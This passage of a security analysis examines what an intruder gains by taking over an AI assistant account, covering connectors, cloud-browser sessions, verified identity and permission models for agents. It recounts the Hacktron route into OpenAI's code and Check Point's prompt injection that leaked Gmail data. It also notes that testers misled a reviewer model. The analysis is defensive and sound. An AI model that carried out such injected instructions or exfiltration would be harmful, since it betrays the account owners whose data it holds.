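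Scopes limit what the intruder can do. If the owner gave ChatGPT permission only to read a calendar, Google will refuse ChatGPT's requests to change it, whoever is using the account. To widen the grant, the intruder would have to repeat step 2 by signing in to Google as the owner.

ChatGPT's own settings are a much weaker limit in a takeover. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists permission levels from "Always ask", which covers even reading, to "Allow all actions", which some apps offer. ChatGPT may show a card asking the user to approve riskier actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but an intruder using the account would see that card and could approve the action. OpenAI also says it may refuse some sensitive requests without offering a choice, which would stop an intruder too.

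OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that owners can set for their dots and a separate check before a dot acts. An intruder could presumably rewrite the rules. The separate check should be more robust, unless it approves whatever the signed-in user requests.

### Websites where a dot stays signed in

Many websites have no connector, so OpenAI also lets ChatGPT sign in to them as a person would. The feature arrived on 25 August 2026 in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that, shortly before, OpenAI's documentation had said its cloud browser would not sign in anywhere. The cloud browser, which dots also use, keeps its cookies separate from those on the owner's laptop.

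On 2 December, OpenAI began letting dots use saved logins. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that a dot can now sign in with ChatGPT's own Password Manager or with 1Password, a separate password manager. Xcelcor adds that OpenAI's release notes mention the password managers on iPhones and Android phones.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the owner types a password into a secure form, which sends it straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks the page for signs of phishing. With 1Password, the owner picks the login and approves its use in 1Password. These are good defences against a fake website or a model that leaks secrets.

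A site's own login does little against a takeover of the assistant account, because the session stays open after the owner signs in. Voorhees, in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use them through ChatGPT on a Mac. The sessions are therefore tied to the ChatGPT account, not the device used to sign in. An intruder who took over the account from another computer could presumably use them too.

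OpenAI's help page also says that users can ask ChatGPT for a link to control the cloud browser themselves. This is useful when a task gets stuck, but an intruder could use the link to operate the owner's signed-in websites by hand, including for the password changes and money transfers that OpenAI leaves to the user. Only the website's own protections would remain, such as a bank's requirement for a fresh code before each transfer.

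| | Connector with an OAuth grant | Website open in the cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI keeps | A refresh token | The site's session cookie |
| What an intruder can do | Only what the scopes allow | Whatever the site lets a signed-in customer do |
| When the access ends | When someone cancels the grant or it expires | When the session expires or someone clears the browser's data |
| Where an extra check could come from | ChatGPT's approval cards, the connected service | ChatGPT's approval requests, the website itself |

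A connector is usually safer where one exists, and OpenAI recommends using one. A shop's website, by contrast, has no "view orders only" login.

An intruder's access also depends on the owner's password manager. If a new sign-in needs approval in 1Password, an intruder who has only the ChatGPT account can reach only the sites that are already open. ChatGPT Password Manager may be different because it is part of the account the intruder controls. Xcelcor found no help page for it on 3 December, so owners can't easily learn whether it requires fresh proof that they are present. Until OpenAI explains this, they should keep important logins in a separate manager.

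Voorhees couldn't get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac, and some sites blocked the sign-in. OpenAI has not published a list of the sites that dots support.

### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a company that uses AI to test software for security flaws, showed how much access one assistant account can give. They targeted OpenAI's public help forum, community.openai.com, which runs on the widely used forum software Discourse and lets people log in with "Sign in with OpenAI".

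rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, as the three researchers sign themselves, explain that they expected the shared sign-in to offer a path from the forum to OpenAI's other services. First they had to break into the forum. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the software that Discourse uses to process uploaded pictures. It found that one component lacked security fixes which its developers had already made, and this let the researchers take control of the forum's server.

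| Date (2026) and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers begin to examine how the forum handles uploaded images. |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum's server. |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' ChatGPT accounts, open a harmless change request in OpenAI's internal code through Codex, tell OpenAI and stop testing. |
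| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix on its side, about 14 hours after the first report. |
| 27–28 July | Discourse has its own fix ready, then publishes a warning to everyone who runs the software. |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500. |
| 13 September | Hacktron publishes its account. |

When someone uses "Sign in with OpenAI" on the forum, the forum has to trust OpenAI to identify that person. OpenAI should not have to trust the forum with anything more, since a help forum does not need access to anyone's private chats. But OpenAI had misconfigured its sign-in system, so whoever controlled the forum could get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there, including ordinary users as well as employees.

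Employees had connected Codex to GitHub, so GitHub accepted what Codex did as the employees' own work, as it was designed to. The researchers needed no GitHub password. They proved their access without reading anything sensitive by opening a harmless pull request, which proposes a change for other programmers to review. They believe the same accounts could have given them access to Slack and email, but they did not try this.

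A stronger sign-in method, such as a passkey, would probably not have protected the employees. They logged in to a real OpenAI forum through OpenAI's real sign-in page, where a passkey would have worked normally.

OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* describes a sign-in that gives an outside site the person's name, email address and profile picture, and requires separate permission for access to data or connected apps. This separation is the right design, and nothing suggests that the forum's flaw affects it. But it holds only if OpenAI configures every participating site correctly, and OpenAI is now adding partners such as Notion, GitLab and HubSpot.

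Claude helped researchers find a flaw in ordinary image software, although the headline of CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* could suggest that one AI model attacked another. Claude's help was still important, because the researchers went from their first look at the forum to OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours.

OpenAI stressed that its bounty programme excluded testing of the forum and that it paid the $6,500 for the flaw in its own sign-in system. That is a small sum for a route into a company's source code, but OpenAI had some reason to be strict, since rewarding an attack on an excluded target would encourage others to ignore the rules. The researchers also entered employees' accounts several hours after reporting the problem. They could probably have demonstrated the sign-in flaw with their own account, but that would not have shown that the route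 led to internal code.

### Check Point's demonstration with a connected Gmail account

An attacker can also use an assistant's permissions without getting into the account. The security company Check Point demonstrated this with a ChatGPT account connected to Gmail, as eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports.

The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session, which could happen if the victim pasted in a copied prompt, opened a shared conversation, or used a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else). After that, an ordinary message from the victim was enough to set off the attack. ChatGPT answered the message and also looked for hidden commands from the attacker. In the demonstration, it read data from the victim's Gmail and passed it on.

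The stolen data travelled through OpenAI's own systems. ChatGPT runs code in separate compartments that should not be able to communicate. Check Point found that all of them could reach an internal service that supplies software packages, and that code in one compartment could leave data in the service's records for code in another to read. The attacker used another ChatGPT account to collect the victim's mail and needed no outside server.

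This is another case of a confused deputy. Radware had shown a similar result a year earlier with an attack called ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to a server the attacker controlled. Blocking suspicious outside addresses might stop an attack like ShadowLeak, but it would not have stopped Check Point's.

The channel was no longer available by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal service. This removes one way to carry data out but doesn't stop prompt injection.

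An intruder who takes over the account has the same Gmail permission as Check Point's attacker, but more control over it. With the setting at "Always ask", ChatGPT should ask for approval before it reads any mail. A victim who had asked only for a pasta recipe might wonder why, but after a takeover the intruder is the one asked and can approve. An intruder can also reword a failed prompt or move from the mail to the calendar, whereas Check Point's attacker had to wait for the victim to write something.

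### A worked example with four connections

Suppose an intruder has just taken over a freelance programmer's ChatGPT account. Its connectors can read and send mail, read a calendar but not change it, and read private code and propose changes to it. The programmer's payment card is in ChatGPT Wallet.

The intruder can read years of contracts and invoices in the mailbox and write to clients from the programmer's real address. The calendar shows when the programmer will be on a plane and unlikely to notice anything. The repository may contain passwords left in the code by mistake. The intruder can also buy things with the card if they pass the Wallet's approval check.

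The mailbox also leads to accounts that the programmer never connected to the assistant:

1. The intruder goes to another website, such as a shop, enters the programmer's email address and says the password is lost.
2. The shop emails a reset link to the programmer.
3. The intruder finds the email through the assistant, opens the link and chooses a new password.

ChatGPT accounts have the same weakness. OpenAI sends the password reset email to the mailbox the user signed up with (*How do I change my account password?*). It also lets a user who can't complete a prompt on the phone receive a one-time code by email (*Why am I being asked to verify my login?*). If the programmer used the connected mailbox to sign up for ChatGPT, an intruder with a stolen session might reset the ChatGPT password and keep access after the session expires. Advanced Account Security prevents this.

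An intruder can't get into every account by resetting its password through email. People who sign up for a site with Google, Microsoft or Apple have no separate password to reset, and some services require a second factor that isn't sent by email. The assistant might also refuse to hand over a reset link, as it should. But if a dot's browser is signed in to the mailbox's website, the intruder could take control of the browser and read the mail without asking the model.

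In the first section's examples, h, the hourly harm from an intruder's actions, is $200. The next table shows one way to arrive at that figure. h is the sum, over all routes, of the loss each would cause multiplied by the chance of that loss in a given hour. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Loss × chance per hour | Added to h |
|---|---|---|
| A client pays an invoice on which the intruder changed the bank details | $6,000 × 1% | $60 |
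| Calendar | No loss by itself | $0 |
| The intruder misuses private code or a password found in it | $5,000 × 0.8% | $40 |
| Purchases with the card | $400 × 5% | $20 |
| Ten valuable accounts that email can reset | 10 × $400 × 2% | $80 |
| Total | | $200 |

The zero for calendar access is a little misleading, because knowing when the programmer is travelling makes the invoice fraud more likely to succeed. The table also excludes the harm from reading the mail, which is a separate term, D, in the formula.

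Changing one thing at a time shows which connections matter most:

| Change | h |
|---|---|
| None | $200 |
| The card works only with a phone that the owner registered earlier | $180 |
| The mail connector can read but not send | $140 |
| The ten accounts no longer accept a reset by email alone | $120 |
| No mail connector | $60 |

The mailbox accounts for $140 of the $200, or 70%. Making it read-only is a sensible step, but it doesn't prevent password resets, which account for $80, because the intruder only has to read the emails.

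The formula treats h as constant, which isn't quite right, since an intruder can take each account only once. At 2% an hour, the chance of losing a given account within a day is:

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

The resets would cost about $1,540 over a day, not the $1,920 that the formula gives by multiplying 2% by 24 to get 48%. A real intruder would probably also start with the most valuable accounts, so the early hours would cost the most.

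### Was a stolen email account already this bad?

Someone could object that none of this is new. Criminals have used stolen mailboxes to reset passwords for decades, and in the example, access to the mailbox alone causes 70% of the harm. On this view, the assistant is just another way to read email, and owners should simply guard their email better.

The objection is right about password resets, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that assistants have created a wholly new danger. In some respects a stolen mailbox is worse than a stolen assistant account. Someone with the mail password may be able to change it, replace the recovery phone number and lock the owner out. An intruder in the assistant account usually can't, because an ordinary mail connector has no scope for changing the owner's password, so the owner can still open the mailbox and see what is happening there.

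But guarding the mailbox better is no longer enough. Suppose the programmer protects Gmail with a hardware key, and the chance that someone breaks in is 0.5% a year. The ChatGPT account has an ordinary password and a 2% chance. Once the programmer connects the two, a stranger can reach the mail through either login, and the yearly chance that someone does is roughly:

0.5% + 2% = 2.5%

Connecting Gmail to ChatGPT has made the mail five times as exposed, though Gmail itself is no weaker. An intruder who takes over the mailbox may also be able to reset the ChatGPT password and reach everything else the assistant is connected to. This two-way exposure seems a much better reason for concern than the assistant's cleverness.

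Speed is the advantage that people mention most. An intruder who once had to guess search terms can now ask the assistant which clients owe money and when they usually pay. An intruder can also have the assistant watch for an event, such as a new email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that Plus and Pro users could create tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. But part of this advantage will fade, because a criminal with a stolen mailbox can copy the messages and have a separate model read them. Email thieves have long set up rules that forward new messages to themselves.

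An intruder who takes over an assistant can use several services at once, which is harder to do with a stolen mailbox. If the calendar shows that a project review ended at three o'clock, the intruder can send the client a false invoice at four, with details of the work taken from the repository. A strong GitHub password doesn't prevent this, because the programmer has already given the assistant access.

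An intruder's actions may also look normal. The connected services receive requests from OpenAI under a permission the owner really gave, and a dot may search the same mailbox many times a day for legitimate reasons. An entry in the dot's task list about checking mail for invoices might not worry an owner who had asked for something similar the week before. A sign-in to Gmail from a new computer would be easier to notice.

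The difference depends on what the owner has connected. If the owner has connected only mail, the assistant gives an intruder a second way into the mailbox and lets them work somewhat faster. For the programmer in the example, it also gives access to the code and the card, which contribute $60 an hour that would be harder to reach from the mailbox alone.

Giving the assistant less mail would help more than asking it to be careful. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that owners can forward particular threads to them. If owners did this instead of connecting the whole mailbox, an intruder would see only the forwarded threads, and not the password reset emails for the owners' other accounts. Owners would lose some convenience, because a dot can't spot a missed bill in mail it never receives.

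## What an intruder gains from a verified identity

Some assistant accounts include proof of the owner's identity. The service checked that identity once and treats anyone who signs in afterwards as the owner.

Companies rely on a verified identity for different purposes. The assistant's provider may check a user's identity before unlocking restricted features, another website may accept the assistant account as a login, and an agent may have to show a shop or bank who it is acting for.

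### Checks by the provider

The best-documented identity check is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI checks the person because the wording of the request doesn't reveal which.

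Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new customers. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona, an identity-checking company, carries out the verification, and OpenAI decides what access to give. An intruder who takes over an approved account gains its status without having to pass the ID check.

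Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie as requirements. Persona, the verification provider, keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform but doesn't store copies. An intruder in a Claude account therefore probably can't download the owner's ID images.

Anthropic asks only some users for ID, when they open certain features or as part of routine checks. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* dates the start of these checks to April 2026. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, but Qian could use it there through a connection in Singapore without triggering the check. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that OpenAI announced government-ID checks in April 2025.

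Both companies' checks can also reveal a user's age. OpenAI rejects Daybreak applicants whose verification shows they are under 18, and Anthropic may ban an account after verification if a minor is using it. A teenager signed in to a parent's verified account would presumably count as an adult.

### What Daybreak status unlocks

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue removes the automated screening that blocks many security requests to OpenAI's general models, and Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (attacks that use flaws in software) or bypassing a login.

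| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One sample request asked for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's security prompts. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access. Infostealers do much the same thing, so a stolen Red account could help a criminal steal more accounts.

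Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception. Blue adds only half a percentage point on this test. It probably helps an intruder more with less extreme work, such as finding flaws in someone else's code, but it doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. An ordinary member's account is therefore less useful to an intruder than the 95% figure suggests.

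Organisations' accounts are worth more to an intruder and have different sign-in rules. OpenAI told individual members using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security from June, but let organisations attest instead that their own sign-in systems used phishing-resistant authentication. Access to the most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Programs can use it only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole a key would also have to connect from one of those addresses.

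OpenAI said in an email about the hardware-key rule that members' access can make their accounts "more attractive targets for threat actors", according to Liu in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*. Liu needed the programme because OpenAI's models kept blocking security work.

### Signing in to other websites

When someone uses "Sign in with ChatGPT" on another website, the website relies on OpenAI's check that the user is signed in to ChatGPT. It would receive the same identity details if an intruder were using the account. OpenAI records which site made the request, what the user approved, and technical details such as the IP address and device identifiers.

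An intruder can open any account that the owner reaches through the verified identity. The first partners include Supabase, which hosts databases, and Vercel, which hosts websites. A freelance programmer could lose customer data stored at Supabase even if ChatGPT itself had no permission to read it.

Criminals have already abused this kind of link between two other companies. According to The Next Web's *Dropbox says 5,000 accounts were breached through a Lenovo login*, someone registered Lenovo IDs with strangers' email addresses and used them to enter about 5,000 Dropbox accounts between 4 and 21 August 2026. An old link between the services didn't properly check that the person with the Lenovo ID owned the email address. The intruder viewed or downloaded files in fewer than a third of the accounts.

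Dropbox could fix that flaw by checking email addresses properly, but this wouldn't help after a ChatGPT takeover, because the address belongs to the account. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 Dropbox accounts have been hacked* reports that Dropbox also ended the affected sessions, cut the links to Lenovo and now requires the Dropbox password as well. Asking for a second proof of identity would stop an intruder who has only the ChatGPT account, but it would remove most of the convenience of shared sign-in.

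The intruder's access to another website may also outlast the ChatGPT takeover. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes an attacker who opens an account with the victim's email address and stays signed in. The victim later tries to join, finds that the account exists, resets its password and starts using the account. On some sites the reset doesn't end the attacker's session. In another version, the victim signs in through a different company and the attacker's password still works.

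An intruder in a ChatGPT account could do something similar by joining a partner site in the owner's name and leaving a session open. The owner might recover the ChatGPT account, join that site a year later and unknowingly share an account there with the intruder.

### Agents that carry signed credentials

Shops and banks will increasingly deal with agents, and they need to know who is responsible for an agent's orders. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying an agent by its model, behaviour and cryptographic keys, and tying its actions to a human through a signed delegation.

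A delegation credential is a short digital statement that the owner signs with a private key. Suppose Nadia, who runs a print shop, lets her agent buy supplies. In the invented examples below, the second column shows a credential she might issue, and the third shows one an intruder could issue from her account.

| Field | Issued by Nadia | Issued by an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nadia | Nadia |
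| Agent | The public key of her agent | The public key of the intruder's agent |
| Permitted action | Buy printing supplies | Buy anything |
| Limit | $200 in total | $5,000 in total |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |

When the agent orders ink, the seller can check the credential in four steps:

1. The seller uses Nadia's public key to verify the signature. If anyone has changed a field, such as the limit, this check fails.
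2. The seller has the agent sign a random number, as in a passkey sign-in, which proves that it is the agent named in the credential.
3. The seller compares the order with the permitted action, the expiry date and what remains of the $200.
4. The seller looks the credential up in a registry to see whether Nadia has cancelled it.

A thief who copies only the credential fails at step 2, but one who controls Nadia's agent passes. That thief can still spend only what is left of the $200, and only on supplies. The spending limit works only if someone keeps a running total. If ten sellers each checked the limit separately, the agent could spend $2,000.

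The protection disappears if the intruder controls the account that issues credentials, because the intruder can then choose the limits and issue a credential that has a genuine signature and passes all four steps. Rules that let an agent pass on only part of its authority to another agent don't help either if the intruder wrote the original credential.

Whether an intruder can issue new credentials in Nadia's name depends on where her private key is. If the provider stores it and signs whatever the signed-in user requests, a stolen session is enough. If the key is in her phone or hardware key and each signature needs her fingerprint or touch, an intruder with only a session is limited to the credentials she has already issued. Providers should therefore require more than an ordinary session to issue credentials. Any that an intruder issued could also remain valid after Nadia changed her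 password, until they expired or she found and cancelled them.

Ramil and colleagues leave stolen employee credentials out of their threat model. This is reasonable in a paper about identifying agents, but their security proofs therefore don't cover a takeover of the owner's account. They also want to stop owners from denying responsibility for what their agents do. After a takeover, this would work against Nadia, because the signature proves only that someone used her key.

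### The trade in verified accounts

Identity checks are useful against people who open accounts in bulk. Kirk describes an AI video company whose free trial received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in one month from 251 internet addresses. Few fraudsters could find a real person with a passport for each attempt. But the checks also create a market for accounts that have already passed them.

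The market in verified accounts is well established outside AI. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) reports that Resistant AI, a fraud-detection company, bought an account to test whether criminals could get a bank account that had already passed its identity checks. Sellers often include the linked email account and the documents used to open the bank account. Resistant AI's *I need a verified US account, how can I buy?* explains that the buyer may need those documents to pass later checks.

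The evidence for AI accounts is weaker. *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, published on Hudson Rock's site InfoStealers, shows forum threads advertising pre-verified accounts on AI platforms. It doesn't estimate how many have sold, and Hudson Rock sells protection against this kind of crime.

According to Qian, some sellers get accounts through the checks with AI-generated IDs and deepfakes, while others travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit real people to complete the verification. Qian learned of this recruitment through informal conversations and desk research, so it is unclear how common it is. An earlier black market has been documented around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that registers people by scanning their eyes, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

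Stolen accounts compete with these manufactured ones, so an identity check that makes fakes more expensive can also make honest users' accounts more worth stealing. Suppose a fake account costs a criminal $2 to create without the check and $40 with it. A buyer who only wants access, and values it at $25, has no reason to pay more than $2 for a stolen account before the check. After it, the buyer would pay up to $25, because a fake now costs more than the access is worth to them.

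Criminals also want the identity documents themselves. *Identity Verification Is Broken* (Torpey, 2026) reports that a criminal service called Nexus was offering more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences, allegedly taken from an identity verification company. The FBI is investigating where they came from. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, so one of these files shouldn't be enough to pass its check, but it would give a forger a real person's details. After a breach, victims can change a password much more easily than a name, a date of birth or a face.

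### Blame for what the intruder does

A verified identity discourages misuse because the provider knows whom to hold responsible, but after a takeover that is the wrong person. OpenAI holds approved Daybreak users responsible for staying within their approved scope. If an intruder used a consultant's account to look for ways into a hospital's network, OpenAI's records would show requests from a verified consultant who had promised to do only authorised work.

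The consultant might be able to show that the requests came from an unfamiliar device or country, but criminals who buy stolen sessions often hide their location. Kirk warns that a stolen AI account makes an attack much harder for investigators to trace. Qian expects that people whose faces sellers have used could likewise face legal trouble over accounts they never controlled.

There appears to be no public case of a verified AI user being blamed for a thief's actions. The consultant could still lose access to Daybreak. OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval of a new application, and its support staff can't override a verification decision. Providers should treat a passed identity check as evidence of who opened the account, and look for separate evidence of who made a particular request.

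### Tying the status to a hardware key

In June, individual Daybreak members needed only Advanced Account Security, but OpenAI now also requires a hardware key. It first set a deadline of 1 September, but its help page now lists 1 October for existing members.

When a member registers a hardware key, it sends OpenAI signed information about the key's model, so OpenAI can reject a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager.

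Yubico argues that the rule disrupts criminals who create, verify and resell accounts. Yubico sells the keys, but its reasoning is sound, since a seller would have to send each buyer the physical key or persuade OpenAI to accept a new one. Kirk also reports that Okta has seen no passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is only weak evidence, because fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys where a service doesn't require them.

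The hardware key protects the sign-in, so a thief with a copied session would still have the approved status until the session ended. In Codex, Daybreak is off by default and users turn it on with a toggle. OpenAI doesn't mention the hardware key in its instructions for the toggle. It could narrow the gap by requiring a touch of the key to turn Daybreak on and having the setting expire after a few hours. Most copied sessions would then give an intruder only standard access. Members already own the key, so this would take them a few seconds a day.

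Account recovery is another weak point. OpenAI says that starting recovery doesn't by itself remove Trusted Access, so someone with a stolen recovery key who got through the 48-hour wait might get that status along with the account. OpenAI should repeat the identity check after every recovery. The check would rarely be needed and would take an honest member a few minutes.

### Checking the person again

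OpenAI already repeats the identity check if a member loses Daybreak access because they turned off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key. An intruder who leaves those settings alone wouldn't trigger the check. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* advises platforms to look for signs that an account has changed hands, such as suspicious logins. A new device is common by itself, but a new device, country and working language on the same day would be a good reason to check again.

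The second check should compare a live face with the person who passed the first one. Asking only for documents would miss many resold accounts, because sellers supply the documents. A good deepfake or a seller who can bring back the recruited person might defeat the comparison, but either would add to the buyer's costs.

Most of the people who face a repeat check will be honest. Suppose there are 10,000 verified accounts and intruders take over 100 of them in a year. The provider's warning system flags 90 of those, and also flags 5% of the other 9,900 accounts, or 495. The share of flagged accounts that really have an intruder is:

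90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The other 85% of flagged accounts belong to people who have bought a new laptop or gone on holiday. Locking them all would disrupt more than five honest users for each intruder stopped. When a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process led it to remove access from some Blue members, they had to apply again without any guarantee of approval.

A provider could instead suspend only the special access until the owner passes the check. The owner would keep the chats and ordinary features, and the intruder would lose the access that made a verified account more valuable than others. The provider would still have to deal with the intruder's access to everything else in the account.

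## Permission models that limit a hijacked assistant

Most defences for AI agents are designed for honest users, so many of them do nothing after a takeover. A limit still works if an attacker who has only the signed-in session can't lift it or get around it.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Can an intruder with only the session get past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope on a connector | The connected service, such as Google | No, because widening it takes a sign-in there |
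| Tokens that expire with the task | The provider and the connected service | Yes, by starting another task |
| Authority that shrinks as agents pass it on | The provider | Yes, because the intruder starts at the top |
| Prediction of what the owner would allow | The assistant | Yes, by overruling it |
| Separate check on each action | The provider | Often, because the intruder's requests count as the owner's |
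| Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing data | ChatGPT | Yes, by reading the data on the screen |
| Company administrator's policy | The company's workspace | No, unless the account is an administrator's |
| Approval with a registered key or phone | The provider | No, unless the intruder can register another one |
| Spending caps and waiting periods | The provider or a bank | Not until the wait ends, if raising the cap also takes a wait |

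### Limits built into the token

Scopes are an effective limit because the connected service enforces them, but owners tend to grant more than a given task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that granting permissions at installation suits programs whose needs are known in advance, while an agent works out what it needs as it goes. An owner who wants help with whatever comes up will probably grant every permission.

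A tighter arrangement gives the agent a new token for each task:

1. The owner asks for last March's invoices.
2. The service requests a token that can search the mail, can't send any, and lasts ten minutes.
3. The agent uses the token to find the invoices.
4. The service cancels the token when the task ends, or the token expires.

A thief who copied this token could search for ten minutes, but an intruder in the account can get a new token by asking for another task, because the standing grant that produces the tokens is still there. The short lifetime helps mostly after the owner regains control, because there are fewer live tokens to find. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can otherwise give access long after the user meant it to lapse.

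Agents also hand parts of a job to other agents, and a sensible rule is that authority may shrink at each handover but never grow. Call the actions that the owner allows the first agent A₀. If Rₙ is the set of actions that the nth helper requests, the helper gets

Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ ∩ Rₙ

where ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets. Suppose the first agent may read mail, send mail and read code. It starts a helper to fix a bug, and the helper requests permission to read code and edit code. The helper gets only the reading. If a hostile comment in the code then tricks the helper into requesting the mailbox, the answer is no, and the same goes for any helper it starts.

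Ding and colleagues include "authority monotonicity" and "scope non-expansion" among the rules that agents with long-lived records should obey. They add that nothing in today's language-model agents prevents an expired permission from authorising an action. Even perfect enforcement of these rules wouldn't help much in a takeover, because an intruder who signs in as the owner starts with A₀, and the formula doesn't reduce A₀.

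Another rule ends a helper's authority when the agent that started it stops. One way to do this is a lease, in which the helper's token lasts a minute and only a running parent can renew it. If an intruder starts ten helpers and the owner stops the main task, the leases make all ten stop within a minute, when they would otherwise keep working.

Scheduled tasks need different treatment because they are meant to run unattended. A provider could make each one lapse after 30 days unless the owner renews it with a passkey. A task planted by an intruder would then last at most 30 days, as long as the owner checks each task before renewing it.

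*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) fits delegation into existing sign-in standards. South, Marro and colleagues propose three linked tokens that identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user allows that agent to do. They would also translate permissions written in plain language into fixed rules that software can check, which is more dependable than leaving a model to interpret a sentence. A shop could use these tokens to tell an agent from its owner. But the delegation starts with a signed-in user, so it has the same weakness as the print-shop owner's credentials.

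Connectors increasingly follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools. In the November 2025 version, authorisation is optional and builds on OAuth where developers include it. The assistant must name the server that a token is for, and a server must reject tokens meant for any other. A server may not pass the assistant's token on to another service. A server can request more scopes when a task needs them, so an owner can grant only a few at first. These rules are good protection against a hostile tool, but they don't check whether the person using the assistant is its owner.

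RFC 9470, an OAuth extension from 2023, would do more against a takeover. It lets a connected service reject a valid token and require a new sign-in if the user's last one was too long ago or too weak. If Google did this before a connector sent mail, an intruder would have to sign in to Google, which a stolen ChatGPT session would not help them do.

### Predicting what the owner would allow

Few owners want to be asked about every piece of data an agent uses, so Wu and colleagues tested whether software could predict their answers. They had 205 people in the United States train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests and decided which data the assistant could share with which tool, choosing to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. In five of the requests, the researchers added data that the tool didn't need.

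The predictor combined a language model, which read a person's earlier decisions and a short description of that person, with a program that looked for other people with similar answers. The researchers tested it on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions by 181 participants.

| What the predictor knew | Share of requests it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by this person | 100% | 66.9% |
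| Decisions on 1 to 4 earlier requests | 100% | 77.7% |
| Decisions on 4 to 16 earlier requests | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, using only confident predictions | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The first figure is worse than it looks because participants chose "always" in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The fuller version did much better but still granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. The test also left out every case in which a participant wanted to decide again next time, and those cases are probably hard.

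Wu and colleagues assume that the tools may be malicious and the user is honest. If an intruder took over the account, the predictor would still be modelling the owner, which helps a little. For example, the assistant might refuse to send a shop a passport number if the owner never allows it. But this design lets the user, and therefore an intruder, overrule the predictor. An intruder may also want something the owner routinely allows, such as access to invoices. The predictor might also learn from the intruder's own approvals.

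### A second model that checks each action

OpenAI backs up the Custom Rules for dots with a separate check before a dot acts, and has described a similar check for Codex in detail. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that gives or refuses this permission in the user's place.

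In OpenAI's illustration from its own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The reviewer also did well on artificial test cases, refusing 99.3% of the actions that came from three kinds of prompt injection and 90.3% of overeager actions, such as deleting something or weakening a security setting without good reason. Trębacz and colleagues do not present the reviewer as a guarantee, and they report that testers still found ways to mislead it.

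The reviewer approves some risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them. This is right for an honest user, who may want to delete a folder, but it leaves a large gap after a takeover, because the attacker can make the request. OpenAI hasn't said that the check on dots has the same exception. If it doesn't, the check presumably blocks some actions that owners want.

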